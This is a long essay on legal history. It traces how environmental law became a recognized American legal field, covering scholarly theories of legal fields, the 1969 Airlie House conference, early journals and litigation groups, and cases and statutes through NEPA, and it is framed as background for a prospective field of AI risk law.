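# How Environmental Law and Cyberlaw Became Recognized Legal Fields, and What This Suggests for AI Risk Law

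## What makes a body of law a separate field

American lawyers sort the law into fields such as contract law, criminal law, labor law and tax law. A legal field is a body of law that lawyers, teachers and courts treat as one subject because its problems share features that affect how the law applies. Some fields are centuries old, but environmental law took shape in the United States around 1970, and cyberlaw, the law of the internet and networked computing, in the 1990s. Since about 2020, scholars and lawyers have been trying to build another field, AI risk law, which would deal with large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence.

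Many important subjects never become legal fields. In a 2015 Oxford University Press blog post, *What is climate change law?*, Vanderbilt law professor J.B. Ruhl asked why lawyers think of tax law as a distinct field when nobody claims to practice automobile law. Cars injure people, pollute the air, require licenses and insurance, and lead to many lawsuits. Ruhl's short answer is that tax law deals with taxation wherever it arises, while cars raise legal issues in many unconnected areas.

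Xenophon Huddy, a New York lawyer, championed automobile law and published a treatise on it in 1906. In the second edition of *The Law of Automobiles*, Huddy (1909) predicted that the subject would outgrow the law of street and other railroads. The chapters cover frightened horses, speeding, garage keepers, chauffeurs, taxicabs and sales warranties, among other topics. Huddy conceded that many of the cases had only called for established rules. In *Lewis v. Amorous*, a case quoted in the preface, a party argued before the Georgia Court of Appeals that cars should be classed with ferocious animals and put under the law that applied to those animals' owners. The court disagreed, saying that the ferocity to fear was that of the drivers. The dispute about a new machine thus depended on whether it fitted an old category. Reference books still use the phrase "automobile law", which Lehman and Phelps,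 in *Automobiles*, apply to the rules on a car's manufacture, sale, operation and disposal. This grouping is convenient for an encyclopedia entry, but a lawyer learns very little from it about how any of those rules work.

### Who makes American law, and who teaches it

Much American law is common law, which judges make by deciding disputes and following earlier decisions, or precedents. The rules and tests that courts develop and apply from case to case are called doctrine. Courts developed tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, in this way. They also developed nuisance, the claim against someone whose activity unreasonably interferes with another's use of land, and the public trust doctrine, under which government holds certain natural resources in trust for the public. Congress and the state legislatures add statutes, and agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency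 write detailed regulations under them. Two other rules affect efforts to change the law through the courts or the states. A person who sues must have standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute, and federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption.

Judges, legislators and agencies do not produce equally consistent law. As Aagaard (2009) explains in *Environmental Law as a Legal Field*, judges look for a pattern in past decisions and try to extend it. Legislators negotiate each statute separately and feel little pressure to make it match the last one. Agencies fall in between, because their statutes and politics make regulations diverge, but reviewing courts expect them to treat like cases alike. A field that consists mostly of statutes and regulations is therefore less likely to look coherent than one that judges built.

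Law schools play a large part in deciding which bodies of law count as separate fields. Professors teach from casebooks (textbooks of edited court decisions and notes) and publish in law reviews (scholarly journals that students usually edit). Many schools also run clinics, in which supervised students work for real clients.

The sorting also affects court cases, because moving a dispute from one field to another can change the rule that applies. Property law had long governed leases, and under its old rules a landlord made no general promise that a dwelling was fit to live in. In *Javins v. First National Realty* (1970), a case about city apartments, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., treated the lease as a contract instead and found such a promise on contract principles.

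### Shared features and distinctive ones

Aagaard, a professor at Villanova University, set out to say what separates a real field from a mere heap of rules on one topic. Lawyers have an old joke name for the heap, the "law of the horse": a collection of rules that have only their subject matter in common. (Judge Frank Easterbrook made the joke famous in 1996 by turning it on cyberlaw.)

Aagaard divides any legal field into four layers. The first is a factual context, meaning a kind of situation that keeps coming up. These situations create policy tradeoffs, the second layer. Lawmakers resolve the tradeoffs by applying values and interests, the third layer, and the result is legal doctrine, the fourth. For example, a western river may not have enough water to irrigate every farm and keep its fish alive. The shortage is the factual context, and the choice between farms and fish is the tradeoff.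 It counts as a tradeoff only if the lawmaker cares at least somewhat about both. Once doctrine is in place, it also changes the facts.

A field must then pass two tests. First, its situations must have something in common in at least one of the four layers, and a shared fact or tradeoff counts only if it affects how the law applies. Second, the common features must be distinctive as a set, or there would be no reason to study this group of cases rather than a wider one. A field can be distinctive without special rules, because general rules may produce unusual results when the facts are unusual or when several rules interact in a way they do nowhere else. Fields can also share individual features, as labor law and contract law do in dealing with bargains between employer and employee.

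The law of horses is not a separate field, because cases involving horses raise different legal questions. If someone buys a lame horse, the question is what a seller must disclose. If a horse kicks someone, the question is who should bear the cost of an accident. If someone wants a license to race horses, the question is what the state may demand of a business. These questions involve different tradeoffs and values, and contract law, tort law and licensing law supply the doctrine. Most of the legal analysis would be the same if the cases involved a cow or a tractor.

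Tax law, by contrast, is a separate field. As Aagaard points out, its factual context is partly created by law, because no tax can exist without a law imposing it. Every case concerns what somebody owes the government, so without the tax there would be no case. The same tradeoffs recur: revenue against the burden on the taxpayer, simple rules against exact ones, and rules broad enough to stop avoidance against rules that honest people can plan around. Lawmakers settle these tradeoffs by drawing on recurring concerns, such as fairness between people with similar incomes. The resulting doctrine, on matters such as what counts as income or which expenses a taxpayer may deduct, applies to horse breeders and car dealers alike.

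Easterbrook had also wanted the study of a field to illuminate the law in general. Aagaard calls this quality transcendence and treats it as a bonus, so a subject can be a field even if it helps lawyers only with its own problems. Tax law has this quality, since scholars have used the tax code to draw general lessons about how to read statutes.

Scholars disagree about how much unity a field needs. Dan Tarlock, a leading environmental law scholar, argued in 2004 that "real law" needs a set of distinctive, fundamental principles, and proposed five for environmental law. Aagaard thinks this looks for unity in the wrong layer. On Aagaard's account, environmental doctrine has no unifying core of principles. Shared facts hold the field together instead. It deals with physical resources that belong in some sense to the public, and the uses of those resources are so entangled that one person's use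 repeatedly interferes with another's. Aagaard has the stronger argument, because Tarlock's standard would exclude a subject whose existence neither Tarlock nor any practicing lawyer doubts. But Aagaard's test is looser. With four layers to search, a determined advocate will nearly always find something that a group of cases has in common, so whether the group counts as a field depends mostly on whether that common feature is legally relevant.

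Aagaard also allows for subjects that have little law yet. Scholars could have worked out a framework for cyberlaw before any law of cyberspace existed, as long as cyberspace itself existed. For an established body of law, however, a framework that matches hardly any of the existing doctrine does not describe a field.

### When the old rules stop working

Aagaard's test sorts bodies of law at a given moment, but it does not explain why a new field appears when it does. Ruhl and Salzman (2013) model this in *Climate Change Meets the Law of the Horse* to ask whether adaptation to climate change would produce its own field.

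They borrowed the idea from water engineering. Anyone who builds a dam or a storm drain assumes that rainfall will vary, but only within the range that past records show. Engineers call this assumption stationarity. In 2010 planners in Seattle wanted to lay a quarter of a billion dollars' worth of drain pipes, meant to last 75 years, and asked how wide the pipes should be. The city's meteorologist could not tell them, because a changing climate had made the past century of records an unreliable guide. Ruhl and Salzman's claim is that law rests on similar assumptions, social and economic as well as natural. Family law, for example, depends on assumptions about what a family is. Their model has three steps:

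1. Find the range of conditions that people took for granted when they made the existing rules.
2. Estimate how far some change will push conditions outside that range.
3. Ask whether lawyers can stretch the old rules to cover the new conditions, or must alter or abandon them.

Pollution is their main test case. Before the 1970s, Americans brought pollution disputes mostly as common-law claims, especially nuisance. Nuisance worked when one neighbor's smoke spoiled another's land, the cause was plain, and a court could easily order a remedy. By the late 1960s, a typical pollution problem had many sources, victims spread over a wide area, and causes that were scientifically difficult to trace. Courts could have made smaller changes, such as using class actions or special environmental courts. Instead, in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court said that a private lawsuit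 was the wrong place to solve air pollution and that the wider problem was a job for government. It let a cement plant keep running and pay its neighbors damages. Congress soon passed a series of federal pollution statutes.

The model also explains why the law of horses is not a separate field, since the assumptions behind the rules on horses never came under strain. Cars are a more instructive example because they changed American life about as much as any machine has, yet lawyers coped by extending tort, contract and licensing rules, along with new statutes on speed and registration. Sommer (2000), in *Against Cyberlaw*, notes that the car accident is the standard tort case, yet nobody calls tort law "the law of the automobile". Ruhl and Salzman agree that novelty does not make a separate field unless the old rules break down.

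A new field may not form even when the assumptions behind existing law no longer hold. Some 20 federal agencies administer 140 statutes on the oceans, and Ruhl and Salzman report that almost everyone who studies this arrangement considers it dysfunctional. Conditions have outrun the old assumptions, but no unified field has formed, which they attribute to entrenchment. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that their model is better at identifying pressure for a new field than at predicting whether one will form. The two successes on which they tested the model, environmental law and environmental justice (the law on who bears the burden of pollution), also had outcomes they already knew.

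Ruhl and Salzman give three reasons for deliberately creating a legal field. The first is political legitimacy, because having a field marks a movement's concerns as a proper part of the law. Early advocates of environmental law, and later of sexual-orientation law, wrote textbooks that made the case for the subject and let law schools offer courses in it. Those courses trained lawyers who took its place in the law for granted. The second reason is efficiency. Food-and-drug law, for example, gathers technical knowledge that lawyers in other fields would otherwise each have to acquire. The third is effectiveness, which matters when the existing patchwork of law fails to solve a problem, as nuisance law failed to solve pollution.

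Ruhl and Salzman stress that the founders of environmental law intended to create a field. In the Oxford University Press post two years later, Ruhl cautions that nobody can simply declare a field, because one "forms organically over time and has to make sense." The two statements are consistent if intention is sometimes necessary but never sufficient. They leave open how much of a field's success to credit to its organizers.

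### Acceptance and its outward signs

Wendy Mariner, a health law scholar at Boston University, concluded that no ultimate authority exists for defining a field. Practitioners may define one to suit their own purposes or tastes, and "the test of its validity lies in whether others accept it" (Mariner 2009, *Toward An Architecture of Health Law*, quoted in Ruhl and Salzman). On this view, a field exists when lawyers accept it as one, and Aagaard's layers are at most one reason they might do so. History gives Mariner some support. Nineteenth-century American lawyers wrote treatises on the law of highways (1857), railways (1858) and telegraphs (1868), each of which presented its subject as a body of law worth a book.

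Acceptance has the advantage that an outsider can look for it. Five signs of recognition make it possible to compare one field with another:

- Journals: law reviews or other periodicals on the subject, as opposed to scattered articles in general ones.
- Courses and casebooks: regular teaching, clinics included, with a textbook that allows people other than the pioneers to teach it.
- Standing organizations: research centers, bar association sections, public-interest law firms and other bodies that outlast a single conference or grant.
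- Doctrine: rules and tests that courts develop for the subject's problems and apply from case to case.
- Influence on legislation: statutes whose content people in the field helped to shape. A statute on the subject is not enough, since legislators may have been answering a disaster or an industry.

Some signs of a separate legal field are easier to establish than others. A determined group with money can start a journal, teach a course and open a center, but doctrine and legislation depend on judges and legislators, who have their own reasons for acting.

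None of the five proves that a subject is coherent, and equine law is the clearest example. Kentucky has many horse lawyers, and its state bar has an Equine Law Section, which sponsored breakfast at the University of Kentucky College of Law's *37th Annual National Conference on Equine Law* (2023). The conference included a yearly update on the case law and a session on the national anti-doping program for racehorses. The next meeting, UK/CLE's *41st Annual National Conference on Equine Law*, is due in April 2027. Students there also edit the University of Kentucky College of Law's *Kentucky Journal of Equine, Ag & Natural Resources Law*, which invites manuscripts on the environment, natural resources, land use and energy. Yet Ruhl and Salzman write that calling someone a "horse lawyer" is meaningless, though they admit in a footnote that one law firm runs an equine law blog. Aagaard explains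 that law firms form practice groups to attract an industry's business, and schools offer courses on subjects that students like. Both can be useful without any distinctive body of law behind them.

Health law is a stronger example because its own scholars doubt its unity. Elhauge (2006) finds no common intellectual framework in it, with judges, regulators and legislators each reasoning from a separate field without checking whether doctrines in other fields will undermine the result. Greely (2006) responds that the practice of health law is huge and growing, but admits having no statistics to prove it. Boston University's health law program, meanwhile, has reached its 70th anniversary, which Robertson and Outterson mark with an essay on Mariner and the program's other founders.

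A subject can also be a recognized academic field without being a specialty among practicing lawyers. One example is the law of remedies, which covers what a court should do once someone has broken a legal duty. Lawyers do not specialize in it, as Douglas Laycock, a leading remedies scholar, observed in a history of the field, so professors had to develop it by themselves. When lawyers do organize their work around a subject, Aagaard notes, they create a demand for practice guides, conferences, research and courses, and the subject tends to be recognized as a field sooner.

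## How environmental law was organized from 1969 to the mid-1970s

On September 11 and 12, 1969, a group of lawyers, law teachers and scientists met at Airlie House, a rural conference center near Warrenton, Virginia, to discuss how to use the law to protect the environment. Conservation groups had already won a few cases. Within two years of the meeting, American lawyers also had their first journal of environmental law, their first casebook on it and their first institute to keep track of the field.

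### The Airlie House conference

The Conservation Foundation, a Washington nonprofit, sponsored the meeting with the Conservation and Research Foundation. The sponsors closed it to the public, but The New York Times reported on the discussions, and the Environmental Law Institute's *A Group Launches a Law Movement* (2019) retells that report. The newspaper already called environmental law a "new field", so the name was in use before the participants had set anything up.

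Most of them were young lawyers. The best known was Ralph Nader, who was then moving from car safety to consumer protection in general. Victor Yannacone, a Long Island lawyer, had sued to stop the spraying of the pesticide DDT. David Sive was a pioneer of environmental litigation in New York, and James Moorman later headed the Justice Department's environmental division.

The participants thought environmental suits were failing because of assumptions built into the law. Courts expected a dispute between two individuals, treated government decisions as beyond challenge, and presumed the public should put up with some inconvenience for the sake of private enterprise. Plaintiffs also faced practical obstacles. They had to prove the harm, companies quickly hired the available expert witnesses, and conservation groups had little money. Yannacone told the meeting, "We have to invent causes of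 action," meaning legal grounds for a suit.

Most of the strategies the lawyers discussed extended older law. They considered nuisance suits, the public trust doctrine, and a new kind of mass action on behalf of many people. They also asked whether the Ninth Amendment, which says that the people keep rights the Constitution does not list, could support a right to a decent environment.

A month later, Time's *Conservation* (1969) described the progress of some of these ideas. The public trust doctrine had mainly protected navigation and fishing on submerged lands, but it had also stopped developers from filling in several lakes around Madison, Wisconsin. The Washington lawyer Anthony Roisman believed that courts could extend it to cover a clean environment. Nuisance law rarely applied until the damage was done. Two Chicago aldermen were suing the three big carmakers for $3 billion over air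 pollution under antitrust law. Malcolm Baldwin, a Conservation Foundation lawyer who had been at Airlie House, told Time that the biggest problem was "getting a legal handle" on things that people could see were wrong.

The published accounts of the conference record neither an agreed definition of environmental law nor a reason for leaving it undefined. The participants may not have needed a definition. They agreed on the obstacles they faced, and they decided to build a service for collecting the law, whose editors would need only a rough sense of what belonged in it.

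### The institute and its reporter

The main proposal at the conference was a prospectus for a monthly *Environmental Law Reporter*, which would collect environmental statutes, regulations and court decisions and analyze new developments. According to the Environmental Law Institute's own history, the participants warmly endorsed the idea, and this began a successful effort to get money from the Ford Foundation. The Conservation Foundation and the Public Law Education Institute guided the founding of the Environmental Law Institute, which legally came into existence on December 22, 1969. The *Reporter* began publication in January 1971.

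Some participants had wanted something more ambitious and had discussed a nationwide conservation law organization, with a national center and regional branches that would organize lawyers on a partly volunteer basis. The conference appointed Sydney Howe, the Conservation Foundation's president, to lead a committee on how to set one up. The committee's work produced a publisher and research center, and other groups took on most of the litigation.

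According to the Environmental Law Institute's anniversary essay, written by someone who attended the conference as a student, the institute soon ran into financial crises because donors wondered why they should pay for a think tank when lawsuits urgently needed money.

A reporter was nonetheless useful to a lawyer with a first pollution case. Moorman (1971), in *Primer for the Practice of Federal Environmental Law*, warned that such a lawyer might face an unfamiliar technical statute, a mass of miscellaneous precedents, or no adequate law at all. The primer began as Moorman's paper for the conference at Airlie House. The *Reporter*'s staff updated it and used it in October 1970 for a two-day course at Harvard Law School, which the institute sponsored with Harvard's student environmental law society and other groups. Within about 16 months of the conference, they had also printed it in the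 *Reporter*'s first volume as a reference for practicing lawyers.

*Law and the environment* (Baldwin and Page, 1970), a 432-page volume of the conference papers, also appeared in October 1970. Its bibliography takes up 38 pages, so a good deal had already been written, even if nobody had gathered it in one place.

The institute competed from the start with the Bureau of National Affairs, a commercial legal publisher that launched its own environmental reporting service in 1970. *Environmental Litigation in Historical Perspective* (Hays, 1986) calls the bureau's case reports the standard service for federal decisions and the institute's publication the major reporting and review service. Lawyers in the 1970s would therefore probably have had reports of environmental cases even if the Airlie House meeting had never happened. The institute's particular contribution was analysis and training.

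### Journals, courses and casebooks

Law schools began publishing environmental law journals at about the same time. According to *A Brief Timeline of Environmental Law*, from Lewis & Clark Law School in Portland, Oregon, the school published the first legal journal on environmental issues in 1970, a year before it offered its first course on environmental regulation. The University of California, Berkeley, and Boston College started journals in 1971, followed by Harvard in 1976 and Stanford in 1978.

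The best source on how widely environmental law was taught is N. William Hines of the University of Iowa, who taught it at Stanford in 1974. In a review of *Cases and Materials on Environmental Law and Policy*, Hines (1975) wrote that no law school had offered a regular course in the subject six years earlier, and that almost every reputable school had at least one by 1975. This was a teacher's impression, not a count, but other evidence supports it. The former Columbia student who wrote the Environmental Law Institute's anniversary essay remembers only two courses from the late 1960s that touched on how government protected nature: administrative law, which governs what agencies may do and how courts check them, and a seminar on oil and gas.

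Students did some of the early organizing. Students at Stanford Law School founded an Environmental Law Society in the fall of 1969, before Professor Charles Meyers prepared an experimental course in the subject. About 25 of them worked on projects such as a study of county planning commissions and a proposed lawsuit to remove lead from gasoline. One student, researching water rights for a class, discovered contracts that threatened two wildlife refuges and helped assemble a coalition that stopped the negotiations. Stanford students also founded a national clearinghouse, which was soon trying to coordinate societies at more than 40 law schools. That figure is the closest thing to a count of the field's presence in law schools at the time, though it measures student interest rather than teaching.

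Casebooks followed quickly. Frank Grad's *Environmental Law* (1971) was among the early ones, but Hines identifies a 1970 book by Oscar Gray, published by the Bureau of National Affairs, as the first. The table's journal dates come from Hays, and its dates for casebooks and other textbooks come from Hines.

| Year | New journals | New textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | *Environmental Law* (Lewis and Clark) | Gray |
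| 1971 | *Ecology Law Quarterly* (Berkeley); *Environmental Affairs* (Boston College) | Meyers and Tarlock; Jaffe and Tribe; Grad; Krier |
| 1972 | none | Tucker; Reitze |
| 1974 | *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* | Hanks, Tarlock and Hanks |

Some of these books were quick adaptations. Meyers and Tarlock reworked several chapters of their water law textbook and sold them as a paperback. James Krier's book covered only air quality, and Hines thought it did the most to set the tone for later books. The law was changing so fast that most books from before 1973 soon had serious gaps. Even the most ambitious book, a 1,242-page casebook published in 1974 by Eva Hanks, Dan Tarlock and John Hanks, devoted 60 pages to a trial court opinion that an appeals court had since reversed. Hines wished for a casebook in a binder, so that teachers could replace obsolete cases.

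### The litigation groups and who paid for them

Lawsuits were expensive, so groups that sued repeatedly needed steady donors. Yannacone and several scientists had started the Environmental Defense Fund on Long Island in 1967. By 1971, the Center for Law and Social Policy, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund and two California firms had followed. The historian Paul Sabin finds in *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015) that the Ford Foundation was the main funder of all these groups. They delayed the trans-Alaska oil pipeline for more than three years, defeated a plan for a Disney ski resort in the Sierra Nevada, and helped push DDT off the American market.

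*Public interest law its past and future* (1976) recounts that smaller and more venturesome foundations gave the Center for Law and Social Policy its start-up grants. Ford made a major grant about a year later, after the center had made its name in the pipeline and DDT cases. The center also trained students from five law schools. Time's *Environment*, from the early 1970s, reports that the Environmental Defense Fund got most of its income from 25,000 supporters who paid dues of $10 a year, or about $250,000 in total. That is hard to reconcile with Sabin's statement that Ford was the group's predominant funder, unless its sources of funding changed over time.

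Ford's money gave it a say in how the groups were run. Sabin reports that Ford forced the merger that created the Natural Resources Defense Council. Yale law students had been drafting plans for such a group since 1968, almost a year before Airlie House. Ford also made the Center for Law and Social Policy wait until it had put more establishment lawyers on its board, and pressed one of its founders to give up either a Democratic Party post or the job at the Center. Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a law group for low-income families, complained that a group needed a chairman like Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, "to get two cents."

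In 1970 a respectable board helped the Natural Resources Defense Council win a tax exemption for its legal work that a group of recent graduates without such connections might well have been denied. The Internal Revenue Service had at first refused the exemption. Its staff doubted that lawsuits for a broad cause were charity in the way that legal help for the poor was. The refusal held up a Ford Foundation grant and threatened every foundation-funded law firm of this kind. The council's allies included Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, and senior environmental officials in the Nixon administration. After a brief campaign, the agency reversed its decision that November.

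Yannacone left the Environmental Defense Fund in 1969 and said that his colleagues had forced him out to please the Ford Foundation. Sabin writes that they had many other disagreements, but he also found notes from a December 1969 meeting at the foundation that describe Yannacone as someone who "could not be advised, guided or controlled." Time reports that the two lawyers who replaced him stopped trying to sue every polluter and chose cases that would set precedents.

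### Yannacone's claim for 1966

Yannacone gives a different account of how the field began. *Environmental Law & Environmental Litigation*, an essay on his law firm's website, dates the creation of environmental law to June 6, 1966, at a hearing in Riverhead, Long Island. In that case, *Yannacone v. Dennison*, he sued over the spraying of DDT on local marshes. He sued on behalf of the whole public, including "generations yet unborn," instead of claiming damages for a single victim.

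The essay treats environmental law as a branch of equity, the part of the common law under which judges can order people to stop doing something. On this view, a proper environmental case has scientists who can identify an imminent and irreparable danger, and a judge who can forbid it. The essay considers the statutes that Congress passed from 1970 on secondary, and argues that lawyers should never let a court treat the subject as part of administrative law.

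Time reports that the court left the issue to the state legislature, but that the scientific testimony persuaded the mosquito control commission to stop using DDT anyway. Because the court did not decide the issue, the case created no legal doctrine. The Environmental Defense Fund grew out of this campaign and repeated the method elsewhere. According to Science's *DDT* (1969), the group had limited success in court, and its best chance of a major victory lay in an administrative hearing in Wisconsin. Michigan and Wisconsin both eventually banned most uses of the chemical.

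The 1966 case is useful evidence of when lawyers began to use scientists and the courts against pollution, but it is less convincing as the start of a legal field. The claim that it founded the field comes from the lawyer who brought the case, and the field grew mainly around statutes and agencies, whose role he plays down. Hays says that an earlier court decision, *Scenic Hudson* (1965), on a power plant in New York, is often considered the starting point.

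The case for 1969 also has limits. Sabin calls Airlie House pivotal and credits it with stimulating many projects, and its link to the institute and the *Reporter* is clear. Its link to the litigation groups is weaker, since the first of them already existed and others were being planned. Tarlock's Airlie House paper surveyed trends in the environmental curriculum, so some teachers were already working on the subject. Hays argues that the deeper cause of all this was that Americans had come to value their surroundings more since the Second World War, and that lawyers and judges responded. That would explain why so many groups started at about the same time, though not why they took the forms they did. The conference gave people already working in the field a shared source of information just before Congress passed a great deal of new law for them to keep track of.

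### Doubts about what holds the field together

By 1975 environmental law had courses, books and journals, but Hines reported that many law teachers, including some who taught it, still considered it a "non-subject." They suspected it was a mixture of other courses, and Hines gave the proportions as one part civil procedure, one part natural resource law, a dash of torts, a pinch of constitutional law and four parts administrative law. Moorman's primer offers some support for this view, since Moorman told lawyers that their general knowledge and ability would matter much more than anything special to the field.

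Hines accepted the recipe as accurate as far as it went, but argued that critics could have said the same of labor law when it was new, and that federal statutes since 1970 had created a large and complex body of law that affected everyone in the country. He referred doubters to the Environmental Law Institute's new 1,600-page survey of federal environmental law. The size of a body of law does not show that it is coherent, however. On their final exam, Hines had asked his Stanford students to review the Hanks, Tarlock and Hanks casebook and consider whether its themes made the subject coherent. The casebook's main theme was which institution should make environmental decisions. Hines called that theme almost bound to succeed, because most other law courses dealt with the same question.

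Tarlock, who co-wrote that casebook, was still worried about the subject three decades later. In *Is There a There There in Environmental Law?* (2004), he asked whether environmental law was a legitimate field and whether it might one day disappear. By then it had its own "key number" in the index that American lawyers use to find cases, which he called the ultimate recognition. But it was young, it had not grown out of the common law, and courts had not absorbed it into the rest of the legal system. He worried that the law might fade if public support for environmentalism did. Hines had cited labor law as a reassuring precedent, but Tarlock saw it as a once dynamic field that had stagnated under hostile judges and legislators.

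He proposed his five principles as a remedy, since they would hold steady while politics changed. As Aagaard lists them, they are:

- Reduce uncertainty before acting and while acting.
- Damage the environment only as a last resort, after trying every reasonable alternative.
- Allow risk alone to justify a ban, at least for a time.
- Make polluters keep improving their technology.
- Let as many people take part in decisions as is rational.

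Tarlock meant these as presumptions that a good enough reason could overcome. Most concern how to reach a decision, because he thought a field so dependent on changing science could not have fixed rules about outcomes.

David Westbrook had argued in 1994 that the problem was more fundamental. In Aagaard's summary, Westbrook divides environmental law into three stages: lawsuits over harm to individuals, regulation by agencies, and artificial markets such as tradable rights to pollute. Each stage tries to protect nature through a legal system that recognizes only harm to people and their choices. For Westbrook, environmental law will be complete only when it values nature for its own sake. This is a serious criticism, but answering it would require a change in political philosophy that no court or legislature is likely to adopt just to make the field more coherent.

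Wexler (2005), in *The (Non)Uniqueness of Environmental Law*, argues that judges should consider environmental consequences when they make general rules, and should recognize that ecological harm can be irreversible or catastrophic when they apply those rules to the facts. Otherwise, they are right to treat environmental law largely as a part of administrative law. Wexler prefers this middle course to either ignoring the environmental side of a case or making special rules for environmental cases. Courts generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a statute, for example, but a special rule could let them do so for environmental statutes. Wexler was replying to Richard Lazarus, a leading environmental law scholar, who had criticized the Supreme Court for failing to appreciate environmental law as a distinct field.

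Aagaard thinks Tarlock and Westbrook both tie environmental law too closely to environmentalism. The field also includes permits to pollute and cases that conservationists lose, so one side's ideals cannot unify it. In his view, entangled uses of shared resources unify the field. Drivers in Chicago, for instance, use the city's air to carry away exhaust, and residents breathe the same air. Environmental lawmakers repeatedly have to settle such conflicts, and the right settlement depends so much on local facts that no general doctrine emerges.

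This answer explains how the field could last without the principles that Tarlock wanted. It is also compatible with Wexler's position, because a judge can settle a conflict over the use of a river by applying ordinary administrative law. However, it gives the judge little help in deciding which use to favor. The choice of field can still affect a case, as Aagaard shows with a chemical subsidiary that has gone out of business and left a polluted site. If the government sues the parent corporation for the cleanup cost, environmental law favors broad liability so that the site gets cleaned up, while corporate law tends to shield a parent from its subsidiary's debts.

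## How environmental law gained court rulings and statutes

By 1971 environmental lawyers had journals, casebooks and an institute, but only judges and legislators could change the law. They made most of the changes between 1965 and 1980. Courts let conservation groups challenge government decisions and made federal agencies study the damage their projects would do. Congress regulated air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste nationally. Scholars proposed some of the new rules, and others came from congressional staff, politicians competing for votes, and industries worried about stricter state laws.

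### Standing at Storm King

Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric company, wanted to build a $162 million power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. The plant would pump river water up to a reservoir when demand for power was low and release it through generators when demand was high. The Federal Power Commission licensed the plant. When conservation groups and three towns challenged the license in court, the commission argued that they had no standing because they claimed no personal economic injury.

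The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Commission* (1965). The Federal Power Act allowed anyone "aggrieved" by a commission order to seek review, and it protected recreation as well as power supply. The court concluded that groups could be aggrieved if their conduct had shown a special interest in scenery and conservation. It also found more conventional grounds for letting them sue, since the reservoir would flood part of a hiking organization's trails and the power lines would cost the towns tax revenue. The groups might therefore have won on standing without the broader rule, which interpreted only one statute.

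The decision also affected how agencies had to work. The commission had refused to hear testimony from an engineer, Alexander Lurkis, that gas turbines could meet the same demand and save customers $132 million. The court sent the case back and told the commission to study the alternatives and weigh the loss of scenery, but left the final decision to it. The commission later licensed the plant again, an appeals court upheld the license, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene (Environmental Law Reporter note, 1972). Consolidated Edison abandoned the project only in a 1980 settlement.

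### The cement plant and the limits of nuisance

While the Storm King dispute continued, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, showed in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970) how little a nuisance suit could do about air pollution. The plaintiffs lived near a cement plant outside Albany that covered their land in dust. They had proved a nuisance, which under the state's precedents entitled them to an injunction, a court order to stop, even if stopping would cost the polluter far more than the pollution cost its neighbors. In one earlier case, a farmer who suffered about $100 a year in harm had won an injunction against a pulp mill worth over a million dollars.

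Following that rule would have closed a $45 million plant with more than 300 workers over $185,000 of harm, so the majority abandoned it. The company could lift the injunction by paying permanent damages, and neither the neighbors nor later owners of their land could then sue again over the same pollution. The judges considered giving the company 18 months to solve the problem, but they doubted that one cement maker could invent better dust controls in that time. Judge Jasen, who dissented, would have set the deadline. He accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" and predicted that a company that had paid its damages would have no further reason to clean up.

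The *Boomer* ruling compensated the plaintiffs but did not help anyone else who breathed the dust. It supported the case for regulation, though it probably did not cause any. Congress had already passed air pollution acts in 1963, 1965 and 1967, and the House approved a much stronger bill three months after the decision.

### Caldwell and the impact statement

The best-known provision of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) came from Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University. Senator Henry Jackson, who chaired the Senate Interior Committee, wanted Caldwell's advice but had no money for it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis* recounts that the Conservation Foundation, which later sponsored the Airlie House conference, agreed to pay. Jackson's bill of February 1969 would have created a council of environmental advisers and a research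 program, but it did not require agencies to examine their own projects. At the committee's hearing that April, Caldwell said that a statement of desirable outcomes would not be enough and that Congress should include "action-forcing" measures, such as requiring agencies to evaluate the environmental effects of their proposals.

Dreyfus and Ingram (1976) describe in *The National Environmental Policy Act* how this suggestion became law. Daniel Dreyfus had drafted the provision with William Van Ness while both worked for Jackson's committee. Jackson expected the Nixon administration, which opposed the bill, to ignore the new council, so he told the staff to develop Caldwell's idea. Their first version required an official to make a formal finding that a project's environmental harm was justified. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led a rival subcommittee on pollution, objected that agencies would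 be judging themselves and that such findings would be hard to challenge. The senators compromised by replacing the finding with a "detailed statement," now called an environmental impact statement, which would describe a project's effects and the alternatives to it. Other agencies would comment on the statement, and the public could read it.

Jackson's committee had also included an inalienable right to a healthy environment, much like the one some lawyers at Airlie House hoped to find in the Constitution. House and Senate negotiators removed it because they feared such a vague right would lead to endless lawsuits. The impact statement attracted much less attention. Nixon signed the act on January 1, 1970, and The New York Times barely mentioned the requirement the next day.

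Dreyfus and Ingram credit Caldwell with the idea and the staff with the wording, but *Lynton Caldwell, a Founding Father of America's Environmental Magna Carta* reports that Caldwell had the job of drafting the act itself. Dreyfus saw the drafting firsthand, though he had a personal interest in who received the credit. The hearing record confirms that Caldwell proposed the basic idea. He had unusual access as a paid adviser to the bill's sponsor, who wanted to strengthen a weak bill. Caldwell (1976), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, complained that attention to the impact statement had led people to neglect the act's other policies.

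The drafters wanted agencies to fear lawsuits, but they expected most of the pressure to come from budget officials and rival agencies within the government. Dreyfus and Ingram write that nobody involved could have foreseen foundations paying for hundreds of cases, many about local projects.

### How *Calvert Cliffs* made the statement enforceable

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, read its new duties narrowly. Under the rules it adopted in December 1970, a hearing board would consider environmental damage other than radiation only if the staff or an outside party raised it. Nobody could raise it in cases announced before March 1971, 14 months after NEPA took effect. The commission would accept other agencies' certificates as proof that a plant met environmental standards, and it would not order changes to a plant already under construction until the owner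 applied for an operating license.

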